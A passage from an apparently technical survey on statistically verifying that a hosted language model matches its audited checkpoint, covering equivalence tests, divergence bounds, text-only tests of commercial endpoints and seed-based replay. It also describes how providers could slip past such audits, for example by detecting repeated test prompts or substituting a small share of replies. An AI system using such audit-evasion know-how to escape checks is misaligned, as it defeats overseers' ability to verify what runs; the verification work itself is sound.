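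A pass would mean that the served model differs from the audited checkpoint by less than twice the floor, which is how much the checkpoint's own outputs differ between runs. This is a reasonable standard if the auditor already accepts that much variation between runs. The runs used to measure the floor should therefore include only changes the auditor would allow without a new audit, such as a different server load.

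The floor can depend heavily on details such as batch size. Price and colleagues generated 512 replies in one batch with vLLM, then recalculated their probabilities. Repeated calculations of a token's probability varied by about 0.03% when the batch size stayed at 512, and by 1.9% when it was 256. A tester who let the batch size change could end up with a far wider margin than intended. The FDA guards against a similar problem by also limiting the observed ratio, and a model tester could set an absolute maximum for D. That maximum should depend on how much the model's behaviour can change at a given distance.

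### TOST on truncated log-probabilities

Equivalence tests on raw scores are still rare. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses one to check whether a tester gets the same result from a short list of log-probabilities as from a complete one, rather than to compare two models.

Each question had four lettered options, and the model's confidence was its probability for one letter divided by the total probability for all four. If a list leaves out some of the letters, the calculated confidence changes by at most the missing letters' share of that total. The paper then tested the effect on expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The equivalence margin, fixed in advance, was 0.02. The difference was at most 0.00006 in all four conditions, and the test showed equivalence.

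*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment. The calibration error was the same with five tokens as with about 99,000.

The paper's second, harder test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, to compare three pairs of measurement conditions. It compared their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, using a margin of 0.015. All three comparisons were inconclusive. For one pair, which differed in temperature, the confidence interval excluded zero but crossed the margin, so there was a detectable difference but it was unclear whether it was small enough to ignore.

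The number of questions was probably too small for that margin. If two conditions truly agree, a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of passing only if the standard deviation of the per-question score difference is at most 0.072. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the tester would need about 1,520 questions, which is more than GPQA Diamond has.

### When a logit error can change the top token

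Under greedy decoding, there is a simple link between logits and behaviour. Let ε be the largest error in any logit, meaning the largest difference between the served and audited values. In the worst case, the top token's logit falls by ε and its closest rival's rises by ε, so the gap between them shrinks by 2ε. The top token therefore can't change if

lead > 2ε

For logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, the top logit leads by 0.1, so errors below 0.05 can't change which token ranks first. On a border input, the top two logits are nearly tied, so almost any error can change the output. If the errors stay below half the lead at every token of the audited model's reply, the served model will produce exactly the same text with greedy decoding. Similarly, a filter's decision can't change if its score is further from the cut-off than the largest error.

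The condition is stricter than necessary, since the two logits often move in the same direction. It also covers only the prompts the tester has checked, because other prompts may produce larger errors. But if it holds for all 2,995 prompts in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 0.1% of prompts.

When the model samples tokens at random, an error in the logits always changes the probabilities a little. At a temperature of 1, an error of at most ε in every logit multiplies or divides a token's probability by at most exp(2ε), or about 1.11 if ε is 0.05. These factors multiply across tokens, so the limit on how much the whole reply's probability can change loosens quickly as the reply gets longer.

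### How divergence limits a change in behaviour

A bound based on average differences is often more useful than one based on the largest error. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the served model's distribution and Q is the audited model's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats. If the audited model gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the served model gives them 52.2% and 47.8%, the divergence is about 0.001 nats.

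The KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each token, where the averages are taken over text generated by the served model, P. A tester can therefore estimate it by letting the served model write replies and comparing the two models' probabilities at each step.

Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a limit on behaviour:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities of any event. An event could be that a reply contains bomb-making instructions, or that its tenth word is "the".

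If the divergence is 0.001 nats per token, the total over 20 tokens is 0.02, and the limit is √0.01 = 0.1. Over 500 tokens the total is 0.5, and the limit is √0.25 = 0.5. The limit would then allow a kind of reply that the audited model gives 1% of the time to make up to 51% of the served model's replies. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 1, which allows any difference between the two models' replies.

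A KL divergence of 0.001 nats is realistic even for identical weights. Price and colleagues ran the same small Qwen model in vLLM and SGLang. On a story-writing prompt, the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for a token had a standard deviation of 0.051, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0013 nats per token. These figures exclude cases where one program's list of 20 permitted tokens lacked a token the other had chosen. Even rare cases like these make the KL divergence infinite.

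Total variation can't exceed 1, so it doesn't have this problem, and Price and colleagues show how to estimate it directly. The tester generates replies with one model and calculates each reply's probability under both. For each reply x, the tester records

max(0, 1 − Q(x) / P(x))

The average of these values estimates TV. Because every value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound that, for 1,000 replies, is 0.039 above the average. If the average were 0.03, the bound would be 0.069, and the served model would pass a test with an equivalence margin of 0.10.

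The two programs would fail any such test. Over 500 tokens, the distance between them was 0.586, so an ideal observer who saw one reply could correctly identify which program wrote it 79% of the time. About half of the distance came from tokens missing from one program's list. The distance was 0.86 when the programs were limited to the top five tokens and 0.45 when they were limited to the top 100. It varied by prompt, from 0.37 for a coding prompt to 0.59 for the story.

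The tester also has to obtain the probabilities correctly. Both programs have a function for scoring existing text, but it calculates probabilities differently than the program does when generating text. SGLang's function gave zero probability to 37% of the replies that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues avoided this problem by making each program generate the replies again, one token at a time.

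An audit done on vLLM may still apply to SGLang despite a total variation distance of 0.586. Total variation counts every difference, including choices between synonyms, so the distance could be this large even if the rate of harmful replies hasn't changed. A small distance over whole replies would be strong evidence that the audit still applies.

### The margin needed to preserve a rare-harm rate

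Suppose an audit found that a model gives harmful replies to 0.5% of dangerous requests, and the auditor wants to be sure that the served model's rate is no higher than 1%. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this if the divergence for a whole reply is at most 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005 nats. For replies of 500 tokens, that is an average of one ten-millionth of a nat per token.

Pinsker's inequality is very loose for rare events, and a better bound is available. Merging outcomes into groups can only lower the KL divergence, a fact that Wu and colleagues also use. If the tester merges all replies into "harmful" and "harmless", with a harmful rate of p in the served model and q in the audited one, then

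KL ≥ p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

For p = 1% and q = 0.5%, the right-hand side is 0.0019 nats. If the total divergence is below that, the served model's rate must be below 1%. The table shows the highest rate each bound allows when the divergence is 0.001 nats per token and the audited rate is 0.5%.

| Length of reply | Total divergence | Highest rate by Pinsker's inequality | Highest rate by the better bound |
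|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.02 nats | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| 500 tokens | 0.5 nats | 50.5% | 18.4% |

Even with the better bound, keeping the rate below 1% over 500 tokens requires a margin of about 0.000004 nats per token. The divergence between vLLM and SGLang with identical weights is over 300 times larger, so a provider couldn't meet that margin after an ordinary software change.

The tester would do better to count harmful replies directly. If the served model's true rate of harmful replies is still 0.5%, testing it on about 2,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests gives an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. This method also works for replies of any length.

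Logits are more useful when the decision takes only one token, as with a filter that answers "yes" or "no". The whole allowance of 0.0019 nats then applies to that token. That allowance is slightly more than the average divergence between the two serving programs, so a careful provider could plausibly meet it. For long replies, log-probabilities are better for deciding when a new audit is needed.

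### What an API's top-token list leaves out

These bounds assume that the tester can see the probability of every token. The endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues found return probabilities for between five and 20 tokens, from vocabularies that often exceed 100,000. The top 20 tokens usually account for most of the probability. *HALT* (2026) reports that their share is 95% to 99.7% across 12 models.

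A list of the most probable tokens is nearly always enough for a short verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used models that answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution was correct, and restricting the lists to 20 tokens changed the AUC by less than 0.0001. Questions with more options are harder to cover. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), even lists of 200 tokens lacked at least one answer letter on 21.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The missing letters had very little probability, so this hardly affected the measured confidence.

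The top 20 tokens leave out more of the probability in open-ended text. In 140 completions, Sneiderman found that tokens outside the top 20 held more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. For GPT-4o-mini, he reports a missing share of 1.15%. A tester who doesn't know how that share is distributed must assume that the two models could distribute it completely differently. This can add as much as 0.0115 to the upper limit on total variation distance at each token, and after 87 tokens the limit exceeds 1, even if every visible probability is identical.

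Putting all the unseen tokens into one "other" category doesn't solve the problem, because merging outcomes can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Suppose a token that begins a harmful reply has a probability of 0.001% in the audited model and 0.1% in the served one, and is outside the top 20 in both. If the other unseen tokens have a combined probability of 1.999% in each model, the "other" category totals 2% in the audited model and 2.099% in the served one. The tester would calculate a divergence of about 0.000025 nats when the true figure is 0.0036, and could pass a model that is 100 times as likely to begin the harmful reply.

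## Thirty-one Llama endpoints tested through their text

Most providers return only text, so a customer checking a model usually has no probabilities to compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test that needs only text (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). In the summer of 2024 they used it on 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. Those models are now old, but researchers still compare newer tests with this one.

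The tester needs a copy of the reference weights, which anyone can download for Llama. For a closed model, a customer can only compare an endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones. Even so, the survey *From Models to Services* (2026) lists no other check that a customer can run alone on a provider's model.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of replies

The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a local copy of the reference model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. Both models sample at random, so their replies vary, and the question is whether they vary in the same way. Gao and colleagues measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two replies are:

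MMD = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If the models are the same, replies resemble the other group's as much as their own group's, so the terms cancel on average. The result is positive when the models differ, because replies then resemble their own group's more.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Dividing by the length gives identical replies a similarity of 1. Suppose each model writes two three-word replies:

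- Reference: "the cat sat" and "the cat ran"
- Endpoint: "the dog sat" and "a dog sat"

The two reference replies match in two of three positions, and so do the endpoint's two replies. The four pairs with one reply from each group match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of one position in three. The MMD is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain this. There are only three ways to divide four replies into two pairs. The real division gives the highest estimate, and the other two both give −1/3. (The estimate can be negative, although the true distance can't.) The p-value is therefore 1/3, so the tester needs more replies.

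With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might answer "drink water" half the time and "avoid bleach" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "drink bleach" and "avoid water". Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the true MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only identical replies would detect this difference, but long replies are almost never identical, so a small sample often contains no matches to count. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel because it detected typical changes with far fewer replies.

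### What the test could detect

Before the audit, Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models they had altered. They used 25 prompts at a time, each with an instruction to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and limited replies to 50 tokens. They altered the models by reducing their precision from 32 bits to 16, 8 or 4, or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4%.

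The test was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions, which matters little if the auditor accepts both. Its power against the other changes depended heavily on the model:

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

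Unaltered models failed 4% to 7% of the time, so the test essentially could not detect the 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Replacing a Llama model with one from another family was much easier to detect, with a power of 100%. The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

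The test had lower power when it compared characters instead of tokens, which the audit had to do because many APIs return plain text. For the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, power was 30% with ten replies per prompt and 96% with fifty.

### Two references and eleven failures

Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful versions of the models, so they tested each endpoint against both references and counted a difference only if both tests were significant at the 1% level. An honest endpoint matches one of the references, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, for the same reason as in TOST.

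In TOST, requiring both tests to succeed makes it harder to pass a bad product, but here it makes it harder to fail one. For Llama 3 8B on the Wikipedia prompts, the power to detect a 4-bit version fell from 38% to 9%, although part of that drop came from using a 1% significance level instead of 5%.

The rule also assumes that both references are good. On a set of 20 programming problems, accuracy was 67% for the 32-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and only 39% for the 16-bit version. Rounding to 16 bits shouldn't reduce accuracy that much, so something else may have been wrong with the 16-bit setup, but an endpoint that matched the 16-bit reference would still have passed.

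The 31 endpoints came from nine companies. Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the results were significant. Each test cost at most $0.93 in API fees, and all three sets of prompts together cost less than two cents for the cheapest endpoint.

Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Amazon's Llama 3 70B failed narrowly, with a rejection rate of 58%, while Replicate's version of the same model passed with 48%. Another table in the paper lists Amazon's version as passing and Replicate's as failing, which still gives a total of 11 failures.

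Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from the reference, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference's, which could be due to a different sampling setting rather than another company's model. The test was almost certain to detect a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, for example. Whatever the cause, users were affected. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 6% on the programming problems, compared with 67% for the reference.

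Across all the versions tested on those problems, the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some pairs were far apart because they failed in different ways.

### One reply per prompt

A provider could try to pass an audit by watching for the same prompt sent ten times and answering those requests with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that sends each prompt only once and uses ordinary conversations from real users.

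For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the endpoint and 100 from the reference model, then scores them all with the reference model. At each position in a reply, the reference model ranks every possible token from most to least probable. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply with many improbable tokens scores high. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 80 of the 100 reference replies, its percentile is 0.80.

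When the two models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so over many prompts the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint serves a model that replies differently, the percentiles cluster. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, converts the unevenness into a p-value.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged each test's power over all shares from none to all. Their rank test scored 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.21 for MMD with the same number of API calls. Neither test worked on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, where the rank test scored 0.049 on both, about what false alarms alone would produce. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training,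 scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

They also tried both tests on four commercial endpoints. Both tests detected a difference from the reference on two endpoints and no difference on a third. On the fourth, a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, MMD found a difference every time and the rank test rarely did. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every character by one position, so the Hamming kernel found few matches. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

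### Small changes and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well several text-based methods detect model changes that providers make to save money. MMD's power to detect 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20%. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version distinguished quantised models from the originals with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is no better than guessing.

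For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, MMD could detect the 8-bit version when it answered every request. When it answered only one request in five, the test's power fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate. The definition of MMD explains why. If a share ε of replies comes from a substitute model and the rest from the reference, then

MMD(mixture, reference) = ε² × MMD(substitute, reference)

Replacing a fifth of the replies therefore leaves only 4% of the distance, and replacing a tenth leaves 1%.

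Cai and colleagues also argue that honest deployments can differ widely. They sent 100 prompts to API services and to their own copies of two small models, using greedy decoding, and the outputs never matched exactly. They also cite the 2024 audit to show that MMD distances can be large even for a reputable provider such as Together AI, but this example is weak because all four of Together's endpoints passed. Their general concern is still valid, since a difference test with enough samples flags even harmless differences.

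*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, addressed this by accepting many more configurations. Instead of two references it used 16 to 19, with different temperatures, default instructions, repetition penalties and levels of precision. It collected 143,955 replies, for about $30 in API fees, mostly from endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter. With so many acceptable references, adapted versions of MMD and the rank test, using 200 requests, never detected a provider that replaced 10% of replies.

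Their own method first adjusts for differences that affect all the replies, such as temperature, and then counts individual replies that remain very improbable under the claimed model. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged each of the 26 endpoints they considered honest in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. But they judged honesty mainly from the providers' own statements, so this figure doesn't measure how many had secretly changed the model.

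The method also accepts some changes that a safety auditor might not. Its list of acceptable configurations includes 4-bit weights, and endpoints that openly served 4-bit models passed at least 98% of the time on short replies. This may suit a customer who only wants to know whether the provider is using the named model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether quantisation has changed how the model handles dangerous requests.

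Some substitutions are much cruder. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of API access. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its replies had the characteristic patterns of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

### What the twenty passes established

Twenty of the 31 endpoints passed the 2024 audit, but the audit used a difference test, so a pass didn't certify a match. Gao and colleagues ran the whole procedure on models they had altered themselves. It detected 4-bit versions of all four Llama models every time, but it detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time and never detected that of Llama 3 8B. A pass was therefore good evidence against this kind of 4-bit quantisation, but almost no evidence against 8-bit quantisation of the two 8B models.

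To certify a match, the tester has to reverse the hypotheses. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, do this for MMD in general, with no particular application to language models:

H₀: √MMD ≥ θ

H₁: √MMD < θ

The square root appears because they define MMD as the root of the quantity that Gao and colleagues use. They offer two versions of the test. One assumes that the estimated distance follows a normal distribution, but in their experiments it passed distributions at the margin more than 5% of the time, especially when the margin was small. The other, safer version adds an allowance for sampling error, estimated by bootstrapping, to the observed distance and declares equivalence only if the total is below θ.

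The safer version needs a lot of data. With n replies per prompt from each model, and replies that have little in common, each sample lies about 1/√n from the distribution it came from. The allowance covers both samples, so it is about 2/√n. Even if the models are identical, the observed distance will be about 1.41/√n. They can therefore pass only if θ is above about 3.41/√n, which corresponds to a margin on the MMD itself of

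margin ≈ 11.7 / n

With ten replies per prompt, the margin would have to be about 1.2, which is 40 times the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so almost any model would pass. A margin of 0.003, a tenth of that distance, would need about 3,900 replies per prompt. For 25 prompts, the endpoint would have to produce about 97,000 replies, which would cost about $54 at the price Gao and colleagues paid for Azure's Llama 3 70B.

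Using more prompts is more efficient. The tester can estimate the MMD separately for each prompt, average the results, and check that the upper 95% confidence bound is below the margin, as with distances between log-probabilities. Suppose the estimates from ten replies per side have a standard deviation of 0.03 across prompts. For an 80% chance of passing an identical model with a margin of 0.003, the number of prompts is

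(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.03 / 0.003)² ≈ 619

That is 6,190 replies from the endpoint, or about $3.50 at the same price. An average over hundreds of independently chosen prompts is also closer to normally distributed, which reduces the problem that Liu and Gandy found. The result would apply to the whole population of prompts the tester sampled from, whereas a test on 25 fixed prompts covers only those.

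Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than choosing the margin. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest margin that gives the test the desired power. When a provider certifies its own service, this rule has the same flaw as Lakens's similar one, because the provider can get a looser margin by collecting less data. An auditor could instead measure the distances to versions known to be acceptable, such as the 16-bit model, and to versions known to be unacceptable, then set the margin between the two groups. If the groups overlap, no margin on this distance can separate them.

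A margin of 0.003 allows large changes in a small share of replies. Under this kernel the MMD can't exceed 2, so replacing a share ε of replies with completely different ones produces a distance of at most 2ε². A served model could give completely different replies 3.8% of the time and still be within the margin. Ruling out even a 1% share would require a margin of 0.0002 or less, and with the same standard deviation the tester would need about 139,000 prompts and 1.4 million replies from the endpoint. For rare harmful replies, direct counting again takes far fewer samples.

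## Replaying or proving a provider's computation

An auditor who compares samples of text has to infer which model produced them. With the weights, or some help from the provider, the auditor can instead check the computation behind a particular reply. In 2025, Anthropic had the kind of failures that such a check would need to catch, and so did several companies hosting the open model Kimi K2.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

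Some of Claude's replies got worse between August and early September 2025. Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

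An auditor who sent 100 independent requests to Anthropic in mid-August would have had a 45% chance of missing this bug. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so sending 100 messages in one conversation would have revealed little more than sending one.

The second bug, a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply. The third affected the fast, approximate method Anthropic used to discard unlikely tokens before sampling. A compiler error sometimes made this method discard the most likely token. An older workaround had hidden the error until engineers removed the workaround on August 26. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Karvonen and colleagues describe these two bugs as one, but Anthropic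 treats them separately.

Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and says it has "strict equivalence standards for model implementations", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Its benchmarks and safety evaluations still missed the infrastructure bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that marks only the final answer can't detect such a mistake. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for discarding tokens and begun running quality evaluations continuously on its production servers.

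Some changes happen outside the model's servers. When users complained again in 2026, Anthropic found three changes to Claude Code and related products, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The API was unaffected, so even a perfect check of the model's computation would have found nothing wrong.

### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, and many companies now host it. Users reported large differences between hosts, especially in tool calls, which are structured requests to run another program, such as a web search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from the company's own API. The table shows some of the results from November 2025 for one version of the model.

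| Host | Tool calls | Agreement with the official API | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 84% (average of repeated runs) | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84% |

Agreement here is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (requests on which both made a tool call) / (official API's calls + host's calls)

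Groq's calls were all valid, but it often made them on different requests than the official API did. Its score implies that both made a call on only about 805 requests.

Repeated runs of the official API agree only 84% of the time because the model samples its replies at random. Moonshot used this noise floor to set a margin. The lowest score in its repeated runs was 82.71%, so it accepts any host that scores above 80%.

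Moonshot, however, applies this limit to the observed score without allowing for chance. For a later version, K2 Thinking, the limit was 73% and a host called NovitaAI scored 72.22%. That score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so NovitaAI's true agreement could easily be above the limit. An equivalence test would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 73%, so a host would need an observed score of at least 74.4%. The official API averages 76%, so it could meet that standard.

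Moonshot competes with the hosts it ranks, but other engineers have reproduced the problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match the official results using the serving program vLLM. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API.

The cause was vLLM, not the weights. vLLM had left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text. It also converted empty messages into a format that Kimi's prompt template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt. And it threw away some usable tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the format it accepted.

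After Moonshot and the vLLM team fixed the prompts, agreement rose to 83.57%, about as high as the official API's agreement with itself. But 24% of the tool calls were still invalid, often because the model tried to use tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to such a call. The official API's perfect record therefore depends on the Enforcer as well as the weights, so a host that runs the right weights without it will behave differently.

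Moonshot also found that wrong sampling settings explained many of the strange benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer set of six checks, which took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. One check uses long solutions to competition mathematics problems, because short benchmarks can hide errors from quantisation or the model's working memory.

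### Token-DiFR: replaying a reply with the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), checks the choice of each token, whereas the benchmarks above measure the results of a computation.

It relies on how most serving programs draw random tokens. Suppose zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The program generates a random number gᵢ for each token from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and calculates

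sᵢ = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

It then chooses the token with the highest score s. This gives each token exactly the same probability as softmax does. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce them. With the seed fixed, the choice of token depends only on the logits.

The check has four steps:

1. The provider generates a reply with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete reply through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in a single pass.
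3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token that it would have chosen.
4. The verifier subtracts the score of the provider's token from the score of its own. The gap is zero if the tokens are the same.

For example, if three tokens have logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are −0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, then the scores are 1.9, 2.5 and 0.9. The verifier would choose the second token. If the provider returned the first, the gap is 0.6.

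If rounding errors make the provider's logits differ from the verifier's by at most ε, an honest provider's gap can't exceed 2ε. When ε is 0.02, for example, rounding could explain a gap of 0.03, but a gap of 0.6 must have another cause.

The verifier runs the model on the provider's text instead of generating a new reply, so one different token doesn't make the two computations diverge. A model can also process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

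### How few tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens. The verifier capped extreme values, then averaged the gaps over a batch of tokens. When the provider was honest, over 98% of its tokens matched the verifier's.

The table below is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. It gives the AUC for telling each altered deployment from an honest one.

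| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

In comparison, the text-only tests in the previous section often couldn't detect 8-bit models at all. Knowing the seed makes the difference, because without it a verifier can only check whether the reply's tokens are about as probable as they should be, and a provider can cheat by adjusting the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model from 1.0 to 0.89, its average token probability matched that of the original. A detector based on that average did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked.

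Averaging can hide rare errors like Anthropic's. In one experiment, a simulated bug chose at random between the model's two best options for 1% of tokens. The average gap didn't reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a verifier that looked only at the very largest gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. Verifiers should therefore calculate several statistics from the same replay, which takes almost no extra computation.

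Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes for each token. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to condense their activations into short fingerprints, and the provider sends its fingerprint with the reply. Condensing roughly preserves distances, so a large distance between the two fingerprints means the activations differed. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, because small changes show up in the activations even when the chosen token is the same.

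However, fingerprints don't show which model wrote the text. A provider could write a reply with a cheap model, run the correct model over the finished text, and send valid fingerprints. Running the correct model would remove most of the savings, but the user would still get the cheap model's reply.

### Where different hardware blurs the result

The figures above come from a test in which the honest deployments used different types of GPU, which made almost no difference for two of the three models. Qwen3-30B-A3B is noisier because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the choice of parts can depend on what else the server is processing.

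When the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU, an honest copy of this model had an average gap of 0.00, to two decimal places. When the provider used another type, the honest copy's average gap was 0.02, the same as for a copy with an 8-bit cache on the verifier's type of GPU. For the verifier to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, the provider had to send fingerprints of 0.28 bytes per token when the GPUs matched and 7.25 bytes per token when they didn't.

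Different software caused even larger gaps. An honest copy running in Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model in vLLM. (These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded.)

Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services hosting Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so that sampling used no random numbers and they didn't need the seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each service. Groq's score was between those of their own 16-bit version and a version with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its score was close to that of one. The other three had larger gaps, but two of these used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A large gap shows that something differs from the reference, but the weights may still be the same.

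### The threshold is a margin, but the test is still a difference test

The verifier sets the threshold by running the check on a pool of deployments it considers acceptable. It flags a provider only if the provider's score is outside the pool's range. Adding a noisier deployment to the pool widens the range and lets more providers pass, so choosing the pool is much like choosing an equivalence margin.

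Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face's software out of their main pool because its gaps on Qwen3-30B-A3B were as large as those from an 8-bit cache, even though it ran the correct weights at the correct precision. They say the user must decide whether such a difference is harmless noise or a deviation worth reporting.

They also suggest a simpler approach of choosing one small change, such as an 8-bit cache, and accepting any provider whose gaps are no larger than those the change causes. This makes the margin explicit, but an 8-bit cache measurably lowered accuracy in Kübler and colleagues' tests, so a provider could pass despite some loss of accuracy.

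The threshold works like a margin, but the null hypothesis is that the provider followed the agreed specification, so a provider passes if the verifier checks too few tokens. Minor changes typically leave more than 95% of tokens the same. If exactly 95% matched, each independently of the others, a 20-token reply from the altered model would match in full 36% of the time.

To certify a match, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses and show that the provider's true average gap is below a margin m. For Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-bit cache gives an average gap of about 0.01, so an auditor who wants to reject such a cache might set m at 0.005. Gaps from an honest provider have a standard deviation of about 0.04. With 5,000 tokens, the standard error would be 0.0006 if the tokens were independent, and the provider would pass if its observed average gap was below about 0.004.

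In practice the replies, not the tokens, are the independent units. The sample also has to be large, because most gaps are zero. A small sample may contain only zero gaps, which would make the standard error zero and let almost any provider pass.

### Exact replay and weight hashes

Another approach is to show that the served model is identical to the audited checkpoint, not just similar. The auditor can start by publishing a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

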